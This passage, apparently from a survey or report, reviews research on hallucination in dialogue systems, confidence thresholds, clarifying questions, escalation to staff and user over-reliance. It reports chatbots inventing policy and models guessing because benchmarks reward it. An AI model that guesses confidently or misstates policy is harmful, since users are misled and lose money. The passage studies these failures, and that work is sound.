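In *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, Pan, Cadamuro and Groh (2024) counted how often ChatGPT hallucinated in each component of a dialogue system. They took 500 samples from MultiWOZ 2.1, 100 from each of five domains, and had ChatGPT produce the output of every component. Three people labelled each output, and the final label was decided by majority vote.

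They also trained a small classifier to detect hallucinations from a component's input and output, and compared it with GPT-4. The last column is a baseline calculated from their counts.

| Component | Outputs with a hallucination | Classifier's accuracy | GPT-4's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no hallucination" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of domain | 6.0% | 95.9% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
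| Dialogue state | 17.0% | 82.7% | 81.9% | 83.0% |
| Next action | 28.8% | 70.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| Wording of the reply | 17.6% | 81.4% | 77.1% | 82.4% |

The next action was the most error-prone, probably because it has to agree with the conversation, the state and the database. In one sample, a customer wanted Middle Eastern food in the east of Cambridge and the search found nothing, but ChatGPT chose to recommend a Middle Eastern restaurant anyway. If the four components erred independently at these rates, only about 46% of turns would have no errors. The count includes some ordinary mistakes, such as filing a taxi request under attractions. Current models would presumably do much better.

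The detection results are weaker than they look, because the classifier was less accurate than a rule that never reports a hallucination for three of the four components, and GPT-4 was less accurate than that rule for all four. Either detector could still be useful, since catching half the errors may be worth some false alarms, but accuracy alone can't show this. Pan and colleagues had trained the classifier on artificial errors, made by pairing an input with a related output from another sample. It was right 82% to 94% of the time on errors of that kind. Comparison with a source is therefore dependable when a program can match exact values, but much less so when a model has to judge free text.

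### The Air Canada case

An error about policy can cost the company money, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024) shows. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but did not get the refund.

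Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The British Columbia small claims tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

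Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. If the answer came from a fixed script, it would have been the same every time, and no measure of the program's uncertainty would have flagged it. Comparing the answer with the linked page would have exposed the conflict either way.

### Why models guess

For some questions the system has no source to check. If a customer asks when the café at Norwich station closes and no tool covers it, the system should say it doesn't know. Language models often guess instead, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to how developers grade the models.

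Most benchmarks score answers as ordinary reinforcement learning does, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers choose between models partly by such scores, which don't improve when a method replaces wrong answers with "I don't know" and fall if it also withholds some right answers.

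Measures of dialogue systems also fail to penalize a wrong answer more than a missing one. Joint goal accuracy gives a turn zero whether the tracker omits a slot or fills it wrongly. When a τ²-bench task requires a booking, the agent scores zero for booking the wrong thing and for booking nothing. However, the agent can ask the simulated customer and still succeed, so it has less reason to guess than a model that must answer a single question.

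In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a journal version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. The paper gives each model's share of right answers and its score when every wrong answer loses one point. The other two columns can be calculated from these figures to within about a point.

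| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 |

Claude has the lowest accuracy, 12 points below GPT-5 and Grok. With a penalty for wrong answers, it scores higher than both because it declined to answer a third of the questions.

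Models from 2026 also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to the website Live in the Future. The hallucination rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. This rate is presumably the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, since GPT-5.5's two figures add up to more than 100% and so can't both be shares of all questions. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%.

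The site divides 86 by 57 and concludes that GPT-5.5 gives 1.5 wrong answers for every right one, but on this reading the ratio is only about 0.65. Both tests also measure factual recall, so they are a poor guide to error rates in a booking conversation, where most of the answers are in the database.

### A penalty that makes honesty pay

Kalai and colleagues propose that a benchmark state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and score answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

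p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only when p is greater than t.

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which the 2026 version corrects.) If a model's confidence in its answer is 80%, its expected score at a threshold of 0.75 is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 0.9 the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline. Stating the threshold lets one model do well at every setting, by guessing when the penalty is low and declining when it is high.

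Models may not apply a confidence threshold just because the prompt contains one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Even when the prompt gave the models the probability that an answer was right, the threshold had little effect on whether they answered.

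Larger models respond somewhat better to the threshold. The four in the SimpleQA test declined more questions as it rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A model may also have a default threshold that the developer didn't choose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, with no threshold in its prompt, was as likely to decline as to answer when its calibrated confidence was about 77%.

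### Keeping the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid this problem by having the model answer every question and letting a program withhold the answers whose confidence is below t. Moon tried this with P(True), recalibrated on labelled answers. The models got about 47% of the questions right when they had to answer everything. From Moon's averages, one can calculate roughly what the program withheld:

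| Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 92% |

So the score could stop nearly all the wrong answers, but only by withholding most of the right ones too. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers would improve this trade-off. Low confidence is also less of a problem for a dialogue system than for a quiz program, because a dialogue system can ask the customer instead of giving up on the answer.

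These figures favour the method because the recalibration used labels from the same set of questions. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, a threshold of 0.75 let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than never answering.

Training can also help, but training a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt has mostly worked poorly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a random threshold in each prompt and a reward that used the matching penalty. The model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even at a threshold of zero. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on example decisions at two thresholds, but the resulting model was sensitive to prompt wording. At a threshold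 of 0.75, it answered only 1% of the questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%.

Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated a confidence q and a program applied the threshold afterwards. They first rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, which leaves the best decision unchanged. The program answers when t is at most q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is then

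- 2q − q² if the answer is right
- −q² if it is wrong

RLCR, the calibration training described earlier, uses this same reward. Training a model to state calibrated confidence therefore prepares it for every threshold at once. After the small model was trained on maths problems, its calibration error on SimpleQA was comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the small model answered far fewer questions correctly.

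Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that a choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers and clarifying questions. Their definition of an error also excludes cases that depend on something the user left unsaid, such as a question about phones that was meant to be about landlines. Many slot errors are of this kind, so their argument explains guesses about facts better than guesses about what a customer wants.

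### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

"Calibrated" has two meanings here. Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often answers are right. Kalai and Vempala instead call a model calibrated if the statements it writes with a certain frequency also occur about that often, on average, in real text. Their title seems to imply that better calibration brings more hallucination, but it uses the second meaning.

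Many facts appear only once in real text, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. Any new batch of text will contain more facts like this that were not in the training data. A model that imitates text faithfully has to produce statements of this kind at the same rate as new text does. Its training data doesn't show which of the unseen statements are true, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all the ones it produces are false.

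The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the share of future facts that will be new. Kalai and Vempala's lower bound is therefore, in outline,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training data grows and as false possibilities outnumber true ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not predict errors about facts that appear many times, such as capital cities. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in tests that the strength of each factor varied considerably between models and datasets, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

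A system can use a confidence score to avoid showing its user a false statement, even when the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone who was not in the training data. The model's best guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a confidence of about 0.003 would be calibrated. With any sensible threshold, the system declines to answer and makes no error.

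In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". The program never hallucinates. But it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in writing, so it imitates human text badly and is not calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though avoiding it means leaving some questions unanswered.

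### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Declining to answer prevents an error only if the confidence score is low when the answer is wrong. A model that has no idea often gives a different answer each time, an error that researchers call confabulation. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, detects this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and calculating

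H = −Σₖ pₖ · ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of samples in group k. If seven of ten runs give Norwich as the departure station and three give Harwich, H is 0.61. If all ten give Harwich, H is 0, the same as if all ten were right.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared how well detectors catch self-consistent errors and errors that vary across samples. They called an error self-consistent if fifteen further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

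| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy almost had to fail on the repeated errors, since Tan and colleagues selected them because the sampled answers agreed. The results for token probability and P(True) are more informative because neither score depends on repeated sampling. Both also got much worse, so the models tended to be confident in the answers they repeated.

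Larger models don't seem to solve this problem. On the science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to about 70 billion, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

The SimpleQA test gives a rough idea of how many wrong answers a confidence check can catch in stronger models. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed, and they withheld the answer if the model found a conflict. Wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. For Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined many questions, they fell only from 30% to 20%. The check also lowered the share of questions answered correctly by 3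 to 13 percentage points. Among the answers that passed the check, 13% of Gemini's and 37% of Claude's were still wrong. Sampling more answers per question would catch some of these errors.

A different model is more likely to detect a repeated error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues therefore passed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5 7B on the science questions, a second model from the Llama family with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. The method needs labelled answers and access to both models' activations. With closed models, a developer could still use another company's model to check each refund promise against the written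 policy before the customer sees the reply.

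## When should the system act, ask or hand over to a person?

A dialogue system should act when the expected harm from a mistake is less than the burden of checking. Calibrated confidence makes this comparison possible because it gives the chance of a mistake directly.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose that a wrong action costs C, and that a question costs q and always settles the doubt. If the action has probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) · C on average and asking costs q. Acting is therefore cheaper when

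p > 1 − q/C

If a wrong train booking has a loss of 50 and a question has a loss of 1, the system should book without asking only when its confidence is above 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.99 to bookings that are right only 90% of the time. The system books without asking, and its average loss is 0.10 × 50 = 5, compared with 1 if it had asked.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the same rule for handing a decision to a person. They also prove that a constant bias in the confidence raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it more. If a model is overconfident by 0.09, a threshold of 0.98 lets it act when its true chance of being right is as low as 0.89, where acting loses 5.5 on average. Underconfidence is less harmful in this example, because an unnecessary question never adds more than 1 to the loss.

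A threshold this close to 1 needs very accurate scores. The best-calibrated score in Sun and colleagues' experiments had an ECE of 0.018, almost as large as the 0.02 gap between the threshold and 1. Measuring a 2% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 labelled outputs with confidence scores near the threshold.

The threshold should also apply to the whole booking. If each of the six train slots has a 0.99 chance of being right, every slot is above the 0.98 threshold. But if the errors are independent, the whole booking is right only 94% of the time, and acting on it loses 2.9 on average. Asking one question that reads back all six values would lose less, provided the customer checks them.

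### Tuning the threshold instead

A developer may not need calibrated scores to choose when the system should act, ask or hand over. If costs are fixed and there are enough labelled conversations, the developer can try every threshold and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Only the ranking of the scores matters in that case, so even the overconfident Tracker B from the earlier example would work well. This argument seems right for one stable service with plenty of labels.

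The case for skipping calibration is weaker when the cost of a mistake, C, varies. If a mistake on a refundable ticket costs 10, the threshold drops to 0.90. If a mistaken timetable search costs 0.5, the system should never ask, because the question costs more than the error. A developer with calibrated scores only has to change C, while one without them has to search for a new threshold for each cost. Doing this for every possible cost would amount to measuring the score's calibration anyway.

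*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best confidence threshold can vary widely with the penalty for asking a question. In guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a threshold of 0.9 was the best of the tuned rules when the penalty per question was 0.01 or 0.02. When the penalty was 0.10, the best threshold was 0.5.

A threshold tuned in one domain can also fail in a new one. For example, wrong hotel names may get higher scores than wrong station names did. Calibration can fail in the new domain too, so the developer needs some labels from that domain whether the system uses a tuned threshold or calibrated scores.

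Calibration also helps when the system combines several scores. It can multiply the probability that it understood the request by the probability that, if so, it applied the refund rule correctly, but only if both scores are calibrated. Even two scores from the same model can be on different scales. In *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that prepares quotes for businesses, the model's token probabilities for its options had an ECE of 0.016 without correction, while its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125.

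### Ways to check

The system can check a doubtful value in several ways:

- **Explicit confirmation** asks directly whether two people are travelling.
- **Implicit confirmation** mentions the value in the next question, as in "Which day would the two of you like to travel?" It takes no extra turn, but the customer has to notice the mistake and object.
- **A choice between candidates**, such as "Norwich or Harwich?", works when the right value is probably among the top few.
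- **An open clarification question**, such as "How many people are travelling?", needs no candidate but takes more effort to answer.
- **A transfer** gives the conversation to a member of staff.

These checks also differ in how many errors they catch. If a check costs q and catches a share r of the errors, its total expected cost is

q + (1 − r) · (1 − p) · C

The table compares four responses when a wrong booking costs 50. The costs and the shares are invented.

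| Response | Cost | Errors caught | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without checking | 0 | 0% | above 0.992 |
| Implicit confirmation | 0.2 | 50% | 0.96 to 0.992 |
| Explicit confirmation | 1 | 90% | 0.40 to 0.96 |
| Transfer to a person | 4 | 100% | below 0.40 |

Whether the agent should ask the customer also depends on what it is unsure about. A customer knows how many people are travelling but usually can't say whether the refund rules cover a cancelled connection. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate its confidence in its next action separately from its uncertainty about the request, and reports better decisions about when to ask than with earlier methods. If the request is clear but the agent is unsure what to do, it should look up the rule or involve a human colleague instead of questioning the customer.

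### Choosing the most useful question

Low confidence alone doesn't make a question worthwhile. If only one train leaves Norwich that afternoon, asking whether the customer prefers three o'clock or four changes nothing. Decision theory captures this with the value of information:

VoI = Σ P(answer) · V(after that answer) − V(now)

V is the expected value of the best available action. The system should ask if the value of information (VoI) exceeds the penalty for asking. For a yes-or-no confirmation that always settles the doubt, the VoI is (1 − p) · C, which gives the same threshold as before.

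Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate all these probabilities, including how the user would probably answer. They tested the method without live users on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping online. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the guessing games (animals and diseases combined), with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative.

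Both exceptions came when the penalty for asking a question was high. At a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. A rule that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty should not, on average, do worse than never asking. Unless this was chance, the model must have overestimated the benefit of asking. The method needs no tuned threshold, but it still depends on calibrated estimates.

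*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the arguments of tool calls. The agent proposes several calls and marks missing arguments as unknown. A filled argument gets a certainty of 1, and an unknown one with k possible values gets 1/k. The certainty of the call is the product of these numbers. If the Norwich customer hasn't given the day, which has seven possible values, or the group size, which has eight, the certainty is 1/56. Learning the group size would raise it to 1/7 and learning the day only to 1/8, so the agent would ask about the group size first.

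The agent subtracts a penalty from a question's value for each time it has already asked about the same argument. It stops asking when the best remaining question adds too little. Suri and colleagues tested the agent on ClarifyBench, their set of tasks in travel, stock trading and three other domains, with a language model playing the user. The table gives the results with GPT-4o on requests with missing information.

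| Method | Tool calls with correct arguments | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| The same, with the tools' argument rules in the prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| Suri and colleagues' agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

The paper's main reported gain of 7–39% is relative, and corresponds to 4 to 17 percentage points. The reduction in questions is more impressive, but the agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed.

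The method also misses hallucinated arguments because it treats every filled argument as certain. An invented bookpeople = 2 gets a certainty of 1 and never prompts a question. Slot probabilities like those from Dey and colleagues' classifier could fix this. The formula also weighs all mistakes equally, so a wrong file name counts as much as a wrong stock order.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (June 2026) trained a separate small model to ask the questions. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this role, task success rose from 17.4% to 20.8% in retail and from 14.0% to 18.0% in airline service, again with simulated users, but most tasks still failed.

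### A short list that usually contains the right answer

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses. den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, use it to identify a customer's intent, such as blocking a card. It takes three steps:

1. For each of n labelled messages, they calculate 1 minus the model's probability for the true intent.
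2. They sort these numbers and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here α is the error rate they are willing to accept.
3. For a new message, they include every intent for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the cut-off.

With 999 labelled messages and an α of 0.05, the cut-off is the 950th lowest number. If the new message comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the number for its true intent is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being at or below the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, which is a reason to tune on labelled data.

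The system acts if the set contains one intent and asks the customer to choose if it contains a few. If it contains more than seven, the system asks the customer to rephrase or transfers the conversation.

| Messages | Target | Right intent in the set | Sets with one intent | Average set size | Rejected as too ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (C150) | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.66 | 0% |
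| Banking questions (B77) | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.84 | 4% |
| A Dutch bank's own data | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.46 | 11% |

The problem was harder at the bank than on the public datasets. The system there would have asked a question about roughly two thirds of messages, even with a target of only 90%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all messages, while the cost rule needs the accuracy on the messages where the system acts. In the bank's data, 9% of the sets missed the right intent and 25% contained a single intent. If all the misses were single-intent sets, the system would be wrong 36% of the time when it acted without asking. The true figure is presumably much lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out 36%.

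Large sets were also a poor sign that a request lay outside the system's abilities. On one test of such requests, the standard method had an F1 score of 0.07. Tuning it on examples of out-of-scope requests raised the score to 0.91, but would also make the system ask more and longer questions in normal use. Den Hengst and colleagues did not test the questions on customers.

### What happened with real people

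Simulated users usually answer every question and have a clear goal, although the one in Dey and colleagues' test had access only to the transcript. Experiments with people are rarer but provide better evidence of whether asking works.

van Niekerk and colleagues gave uncertainty scores to the dialogue policy, which picks the next move, and let it learn how to use them. They trained it by reinforcement learning with a simulated user who varied the wording, for example "It will be just me" for one person. Then about 380 crowdworkers carried out set tasks, such as finding a guest house, and judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Each of the six systems had about 550 conversations.

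They compared a single tracker with two trackers that each compress an ensemble of ten models into one. One keeps the ensemble's average prediction, and the other also keeps the disagreement among its members.

| Tracker | What the policy receives | Success, simulated | Success, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Most likely values | 78.7% | 49.0% |
| Single | Plus confidence | 83.3% | 67.1% |
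| Ensemble average | Most likely values | 82.3% | 64.1% |
| Ensemble average | Plus confidence and total uncertainty | 86.8% | 68.3% |
| Ensemble with disagreement | Most likely values | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| Ensemble with disagreement | Plus confidence and disagreement | 85.2% | 71.6% |

Uncertainty information helped in every pair, although both systems in a pair tracked the dialogue equally accurately. The conversations did not get noticeably longer, and with the single tracker they were about one turn shorter. The single tracker's 18-point gain may be partly luck, because people tested only one trained policy per system, while the simulated results average five.

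The single tracker was also the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 15% compared with 7% to 8% for the other two. Its scores were still useful, probably because the policy learned through trial and error how much to rely on them. The earlier argument about tuning applies here too, with thousands of simulated conversations in place of labels.

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023), in *Did You Mean...?*, tested explicit confirmation on SMCalFlow, the set of digital-assistant requests from their earlier study. A second model translated each of their parser's programs back into plain English. For 100 programs with confidence below 0.6, three crowdworkers each judged whether this paraphrase matched the original request, and the majority judgment was used. The counts of correct programs are derived from the published figures.

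| Rule | Programs run | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Run only if confidence is above 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Run if people confirm the paraphrase | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| The same, but parse the paraphrase afresh | 68 | 40 | 28 |

The threshold blocked most of the wrong programs but also half of the right ones. Confirmation kept nearly all the right ones, but people approved 37 of the 67 wrong programs, so it caught only 45% of the errors. In the cost formula, a catch rate of 45% would lower the threshold for asking from 0.98 to about 0.96, because asking prevents fewer errors.

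The crowdworkers missed errors partly because different programs can have almost the same paraphrase. A booking system can avoid this by filling a fixed template with the exact values, so that the customer sees "two people". The crowdworkers were also judging other people's requests, and customers may be better at spotting a mistake in their own.

Offering a list of paraphrases helped even less. In a separate test with 100 requests, people chose from the list 93 times, correcting five wrong programs but replacing four right ones with wrong ones. Many of the options looked alike, which would be less of a problem with a question such as "Norwich or Harwich?".

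### What a question costs

The cost of a question includes the customer's time and irritation and the risk that they give up. If each question makes 2% of customers leave and a lost booking costs the company 20, that risk adds 0.4 to the cost of each question. With a base cost of 1, this lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.972.

Users probably find the fifth question more annoying than the first, but most methods don't model this. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and describe measuring users' mental effort as an open problem. Suri and colleagues penalize only repetition, so the first question about each argument has no penalty. If the third question in a booking has a penalty of 3 instead of 1, the threshold at that point is 0.94.

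Some questions don't resolve the system's uncertainty, because the customer doesn't know the answer or misunderstands the question. If only half the questions resolve it, asking is worth half as much, and the confidence threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.98 to 0.96. Asking again won't help a customer who doesn't know their booking reference, so the system should look it up another way or transfer the conversation.

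Users don't always mind clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered them felt better understood and were more satisfied than those who received none. They also rated the final responses slightly more useful (5.6 out of 7 against 5.4), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in an experiment have less reason to leave than customers in a hurry, so the study provides little evidence about whether questions lead customers to abandon bookings.

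### Handing over to a person

Language models use very different thresholds when they decide for themselves whether to involve a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was for each case. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. Llama 3.3 70B tended to escalate even at the highest accuracies.

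Some models made better choices when told how much worse an error is than an escalation. If an error is four times as bad, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time without this information, 75.8% with it, and 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5 9B barely improved with the information alone. After fine-tuning on worked calculations, it almost always chose correctly, but this fell to about 84% of the time when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, because the model used a made-up figure instead. A program can compare the accuracy figure with the threshold instead, as it can with the thresholds for declining to answer.

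Keeping the decision outside the model also protects that decision from customer pressure. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), an airline agent correctly finds that the policy forbids compensation for a completed flight, then transfers the customer as soon as they demand a supervisor. A company may want to grant such requests, but it should decide that in advance. The customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) counts clarification questions and requests for a person. Its routing signals can prompt a proposed transfer, but fixed rules determine whether it happens.

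Past cases can help a model recognise which decisions staff want to make themselves. When *LoMASA* retrieved eight earlier cases, its accuracy rose from 71.6% to 89.7% on escalation decisions and hardly changed on ordinary ones. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for transfers by a customer triage agent. However, the agent's accuracy gain over the previous system was measured on synthetic scenarios, so it may do less well with real customers.

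The cost formula is based on the assumption that a person always fixes the problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested this on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. The experiment covered 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. One group of workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, and took over when an algorithm raised an alarm or when they saw a need. The other group handled every chat themselves.

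The agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but ratings for the chats it was allowed to handle fell substantially. Human help preserved quality when the algorithm escalated a problem beyond the agent's abilities. It was much less effective when the algorithm escalated because the customer was already frustrated. In those chats, workers sent fewer messages and did less to find information or offer solutions.

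Only the use of the agent was randomised, so this difference may partly reflect angry customers having harder problems. Only 17% of chats were rated, and the agent is two years old. Still, workers who chose to step in earlier limited the damage better. Transfers therefore seem to go worse as a conversation deteriorates, which favours handing over when confidence first drops instead of waiting for the customer to complain.

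## Does expressed confidence reduce over-reliance?

Expressing doubt can reduce over-reliance, but people in experiments still accepted many wrong answers and sometimes rejected right ones they would otherwise have accepted. Most of these experiments used medical, trivia or exam questions rather than bookings. The main studies of friction turns in task-oriented dialogue used simulated users, so they can't show whether a real customer reads a confirmation question before saying yes.

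### How researchers measure reliance

Over-reliance, o, is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Under-reliance, u, is the share of right outputs that they reject. For yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, the accuracy of person and system together is

joint accuracy = a · (1 − u) + (1 − a) · (1 − o)

where a is the system's accuracy alone. In the earlier experiment with paraphrased digital-assistant requests, crowdworkers approved 37 of 67 wrong programs and turned down 2 of 33 right ones, so o was 55% and u was 6%.

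Lowering trust overall can reduce over-reliance without improving reliance. Suppose a system makes 90 right bookings and 10 wrong ones, and customers accept 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The company then adds a general warning to every booking, and both acceptance rates fall by a fifth. Over-reliance drops from 80% to 64%, but customers catch only about two more wrong bookings and reject 17 more right ones. They also become worse at telling the two apart, as d′, the measure used earlier for models under pressure, falls from 0.80 to 0.35.

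Many studies report how often people agree with the system, which overstates reliance because people sometimes reach the same answer on their own. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) included a group that never saw the system's answers, and 58% of this group's answers still matched the system's. Among people who saw the system's answers without any expression of doubt, 81% of answers matched.

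### What people read into an answer

A model's confidence score can be informative even when its wording gives users almost no help in judging whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people ordinary answers and explanations from three models. For each of 40 questions, participants estimated the probability that the model was right, without seeing its confidence score. The researchers took that score from the model's token probabilities, using P(True) for the trivia questions.

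| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's score | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. For GPT-3.5, their estimates had an ECE of about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers picked roughly equal numbers of questions at each level of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, and participants had no reason to expect such a difficult set.

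In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Both the phrases and the length strongly affected people's estimates. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase about certainty, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A long booking summary may therefore make customers more confident without helping them notice that the number of passengers is wrong.

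### Plain statements sound confident

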